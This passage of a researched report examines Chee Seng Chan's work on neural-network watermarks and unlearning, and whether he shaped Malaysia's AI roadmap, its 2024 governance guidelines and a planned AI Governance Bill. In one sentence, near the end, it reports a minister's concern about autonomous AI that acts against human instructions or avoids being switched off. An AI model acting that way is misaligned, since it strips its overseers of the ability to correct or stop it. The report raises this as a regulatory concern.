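Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, found a way to undo the damage. They run sample inputs through the suspect network, identify units that duplicate or cancel each other, and remove them consistently in every layer that uses their output. This fully restored the GAN-style signature and returned the captioning-style one to its original level, but they tested it on four designs of image classifier, not on a GAN or a captioning model. The recovery also relied on comparing the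 suspect network with a clean copy of the original. Without that comparison, the fallback score stayed near chance for these two signatures. An owner would normally have a clean copy, but a close match between its weights and the suspect's is good evidence of copying even without a watermark.

| | GAN method | Captioning method | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box check | Visible logo | Proposed, no results | Trigger set |
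| Effect of a wrong key | No key to present | Large drop in quality | Drop of 3 to 80 points, avoidable by running without a key |
| Attack by Yan and colleagues | Broke the signature, logo untested | Broke the signature | Not tested |

The Gatekeeper has the best-tested black-box check for text, but its clean record against outsiders may only reflect a lack of attempts.

### The 2023 book and larger models

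Fan and colleagues, including Chan, edited *Digital Watermarking for Machine Learning Model*, a collection of work from across the field. Its 11 chapters cover general principles, techniques and applications, from image generation and captioning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. One chapter describes FedIPR, a method for federated learning, where several organisations train a shared network without pooling their data. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Machine Learning Models* (2023), another chapter, describes fingerprinting, which identifies a network by the boundaries it has learned between classes. Fingerprinting adds nothing during training, so an owner could use it on a network that is already trained.

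In the book's second chapter, *Ownership Verification Protocols for Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, Li and Wang (2023) argue that a watermark can support copyright only if its link to the owner is provably unambiguous and unforgeable. The three methods above don't meet this standard because their evidence against forgery is only experimental.

The three papers also did not test current models such as large language models or diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. Their largest text model was a translator with 1,000 hidden units. The Gatekeeper depends on gates that only recurrent networks have, whereas most large language models use attention, which lets each word draw directly on the others. Jiang and colleagues' repair method does not carry its corrections through attention layers either.

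*Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) includes watermarking and unlearning among its ten problems for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Universiti Malaya's publication list credits the paper to 33 authors, including Chan. Unlearning has become a larger part of his group's work.

In federated learning, unlearning usually requires every participant to help, even when only one hospital has to remove a patient's records. In *Maverick* (2025), Win Kent Ong and Chan proposed a method that needs only the hospital making the request. *Towards Privacy-Guaranteed Label Unlearning in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), which Chan and his co-authors presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, deals with organisations that hold different information about the same people. Its method removes the influence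 of chosen labels using only a few examples. It blends these examples inside the network to create more training material and limit what the labels reveal.

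## Chan's documented part in Malaysian AI policy

Chan's group published its work on image generators and recurrent networks while he was on secondment to the Malaysian government. According to Universiti Malaya, he headed a division of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) from 16 November 2020 to 15 November 2022. The ministry published its National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI-Rmap), a plan for the years up to 2025, in 2021 and formally launched it in August 2022. Both dates fall within Chan's two years there, but the documents don't show that he helped to write the roadmap.

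Chan was under secretary of the Strategic Data and Technology Foresight Division. The division probably gathered statistics on Malaysian research and helped ministries plan for new technologies, since MASTIC, the ministry's science information centre, lists those duties for its current sections with similar names. From 3 February to 4 December 2021, Chan also led the "PICC Unit" of the task force for Malaysia's Covid-19 vaccination programme.

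### Who wrote the roadmap

MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021) does not list Chan among its 12 authors. Nine worked at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM), a different university from Chan's. The other three came from a university in Saudi Arabia, the Malaysian technology industry association PIKOM, and a company, Seeloz. The acknowledgements thank the minister, the ministry's two most senior officials and five officers of its strategic technology division, but do not mention Chan or his division.

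The roadmap also had a technical committee, but the published list gives only its 12 member organisations. Four are universities, and Universiti Malaya is not one of them. It is in a much longer list, also without individuals' names, of organisations that attended online meetings or answered a survey. The OECD's database of national AI policies records consultations with experts, stakeholders and the public. Chan could have taken part in any of these, and a division head could also have commented on a draft inside the ministry without being credited.

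Still, the acknowledgements name individual officers of another division, so they would probably also have named a division head who had written much of the text. Chan's online biography describes his contribution at MOSTI as data strategy and future-oriented planning and doesn't mention the roadmap. His university CV doesn't list it among his publications either. There is therefore not enough evidence to credit him with writing it.

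In the roadmap, MOSTI proposed a Foresight Committee to look out for new technologies and advise on policy, and suggested including representatives of the ministry's "Technology Foresight division". Judging by the name, this was almost certainly the division Chan headed. MASTIC's *About STI Foresight Service* describes foresight as identifying future trends and preparing policy options for them, which fits the committee's proposed role. The suggestion that the division join the committee is not evidence that it helped draft the roadmap.

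An even weaker apparent link is one of the roadmap's 11 proposed projects, an AI system for distributing Covid-19 vaccines and scheduling doses, intended to cut logistics costs by 40%. Chan was working for the vaccination task force in the year the roadmap came out, but the project description names no officials.

### What the roadmap planned for AI governance

Work on the roadmap started with a survey of 173 organisations in government, business and universities. Of those that answered the governance questions, 58.2% had done nothing to establish rules and an ethical framework for AI, and only 9.9% had fully established them. Almost half (47.5%) had no team or committee for AI. According to the roadmap, Malaysia also had no central body to coordinate AI governance, and agencies mostly planned their AI work separately, which led to needless financial, staffing and operational costs.

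Their main remedy was an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit, a small body at the top of government that would report directly to the science minister. It would first set up the Foresight Committee and then, on that committee's advice, create temporary committees on subjects such as research, ethics and law. The roadmap describes the unit as independent and gives it the job of settling all AI issues in the country. But the unit would also have to promote the benefits of AI and help build the industry, which may make it hard to stay neutral.

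The governance plan had four other parts:

- an online platform where government, companies, universities and the public could discuss AI, and which would bring together existing policies on subjects including privacy and intellectual property
- the use of government cybersecurity policy in all government AI projects
- a code of ethics, with the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, in the lead
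- guidelines for sharing data between ministries

The ministry also planned to review existing laws and develop a system for managing AI risks. Several of its targets measured activity more than results. A ministry could meet all the cybersecurity targets and still run an unsafe AI system, because they consisted of four workshops, two monitoring studies and the adoption of the policies by every ministry and agency.

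### The 2024 guidelines

The ethics part of the plan led to MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* (AIGE), which the ministry launched on 20 September 2024. Chan had left 22 months earlier.

The acknowledgements name a team from UTM and people from many government agencies, companies and associations, including Microsoft, Intel, the national oil company Petronas and a federation of consumer groups. Those named include two of the roadmap's authors, Aini Suzana Ariffin and Salwani Mohd Daud, which is a documented link between the two texts. Two other people with Chan's surname are also listed, Chan Chuey Hwye of the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and Yan Xi Chan of the software company Salesforce. Chee Seng Chan is not listed, and as with the roadmap, there are no grounds for calling him an author.

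The guidelines build on seven principles from the roadmap. MOSTI explains each in general terms and suggests how policy makers might apply it.

| Principle | What it asks for | Example for policy makers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No bias or discrimination against users | Audits of training data |
| Reliability, safety and control | Thorough testing, and human control of autonomous systems | Certification standards |
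| Privacy and security | Consent where necessary, and data protection throughout a system's life | Stronger data protection laws |
| Inclusiveness | Benefits for everyone, with attention to vulnerable groups | AI education for underrepresented communities |
| Transparency | Disclosure of AI's use in decisions, and a way to challenge them | Documentation of a system's design and data sources |
| Accountability | Developers and owners who answer for a system's results | Laws that assign responsibility |
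| Human benefit and happiness | Better quality of life, with human oversight | A suitable level of human control for each system |

The wording of these principles varies from one part of AIGE to another, so a developer who wanted to follow it closely would have to decide which version of a principle to use. The text also includes what look like leftover reviewers' comments, including a recommendation to explain each principle once, in detail, and not repeat it elsewhere, and a question about how some additional values would fit with the seven principles. In a sample checklist for policy makers, the entries for safety and privacy are identical.

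MOSTI wrote separate guidance for three audiences, and one person or organisation can belong to more than one.

End users get a list of things to do and avoid, along with consumer rights. These include the rights to know when an algorithm uses their personal information, to deal with a human instead of a machine, and to receive compensation for damage.

The advice for policy makers, including industry bodies and companies that set rules for their own suppliers, covers audits, standards and risk. It reproduces the European Union's classification of AI risks, which prohibits uses such as social scoring (ranking people by behaviour or personal characteristics) and strictly regulates high-risk systems.

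The guidance for developers, designers and suppliers covers an AI system from planning to daily operation. It recommends an emergency shut-off and regular checks for bias after release. If a client hasn't asked for responsible AI, it suggests that the contractor negotiate ethical requirements into the contract.

AIGE is voluntary. MOSTI described it as a form of self-governance alongside existing laws, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. This matters most for the rights that the text says consumers "must" have, because voluntary guidelines can't entitle anyone to compensation. A customer with a complaint would still have to rely on laws such as the Consumer Protection Act 1999 or the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, both of which AIGE lists as relevant to AI.

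The guidelines also do not specify who should oversee the field. Three years after the roadmap proposed its coordination unit, they recommend a feasibility study for an independent advisory agency.

### Intellectual property in the guidelines

Chan researches how to prove who owns a neural network, so one might look for his influence in AIGE's treatment of intellectual property. AIGE deals with the subject in scattered passages. In one, it warns that the training data for generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content, may include other people's creative work without their permission. In another, it suggests that the law could make companies liable when their systems generate content that infringes intellectual property rights.

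The passage closest to Chan's subject, in a sample code of ethics, tells developers and owners to keep the intellectual property in their AI systems strictly confidential, including software, algorithms and the systems' outputs. This is sensible advice before a theft, but it doesn't help an owner who finds that someone else has a copy of her network. None of these passages mentions watermarks or another way to prove ownership.

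MOSTI wrote that the government was still exploring policy, opportunities and risks in generative AI, "including the intellectual property matters", and would cover them in the next version of AIGE.

### The AI Governance Bill

Malaysia had no AI-specific law when MOSTI wrote the guidelines. The Digital Ministry, which is separate from the ministry where Chan worked, is now drafting an AI Governance Bill. In September 2026, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to bring it to parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October he said early 2027. The Bill was therefore not yet law in late November 2026, and AIGE remained voluntary.

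The Bill would apply to AI systems throughout their life cycle, and to both their developers and the deployers who put them to use, as The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reported in July. Gobind has presented it as an addition to existing law, describing it in The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026) as a preventive layer against abuses such as deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos).

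High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). This would make some of AIGE's recommendations legally binding. Developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter out harmful content, according to the ministry in The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In late October, Gobind said he also wanted the Bill to address more autonomous AI that might act against human instructions or avoid being switched off, according to Astro Awani's Malay-language report *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

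On 24 November, he told parliament that the Bill would introduce a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government could find patterns and improve safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) also reported his plans for a Malaysian AI Safety Institute to research and test AI risks and develop safety standards. The government intends to work with the health ministry on mental health and with the ministry for women, family and community development on social protection. One of its worries is that children may become emotionally dependent on AI companions.

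These measures concern safety and misuse. They would not settle a dispute over who trained a network, so an owner in Malaysia would still need technical evidence of the kind Chan's group has tried to provide, and a court willing to accept it.

### Chan's own statements

Chan has said little on record about AI ethics or regulation. In his online biography, which he updated in 2026, he writes that he is committed to "advancing a responsible and inclusive AI ecosystem" that reflects Malaysia's values. The wording is close to a longer title that MOSTI uses in AIGE, "AI Governance & Ethics for Responsible and Inclusive AI", but "responsible" and "inclusive" are common words in writing about AI policy, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a connection.

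The papers and books on his university CV are technical, and none has a title about AI ethics or regulation. His work on ownership and unlearning touches on legal rights, but in it he studies whether a method works and doesn't address what the law should require. The biography doesn't explain what a responsible AI ecosystem would involve, or whether Chan prefers voluntary guidelines or binding rules.
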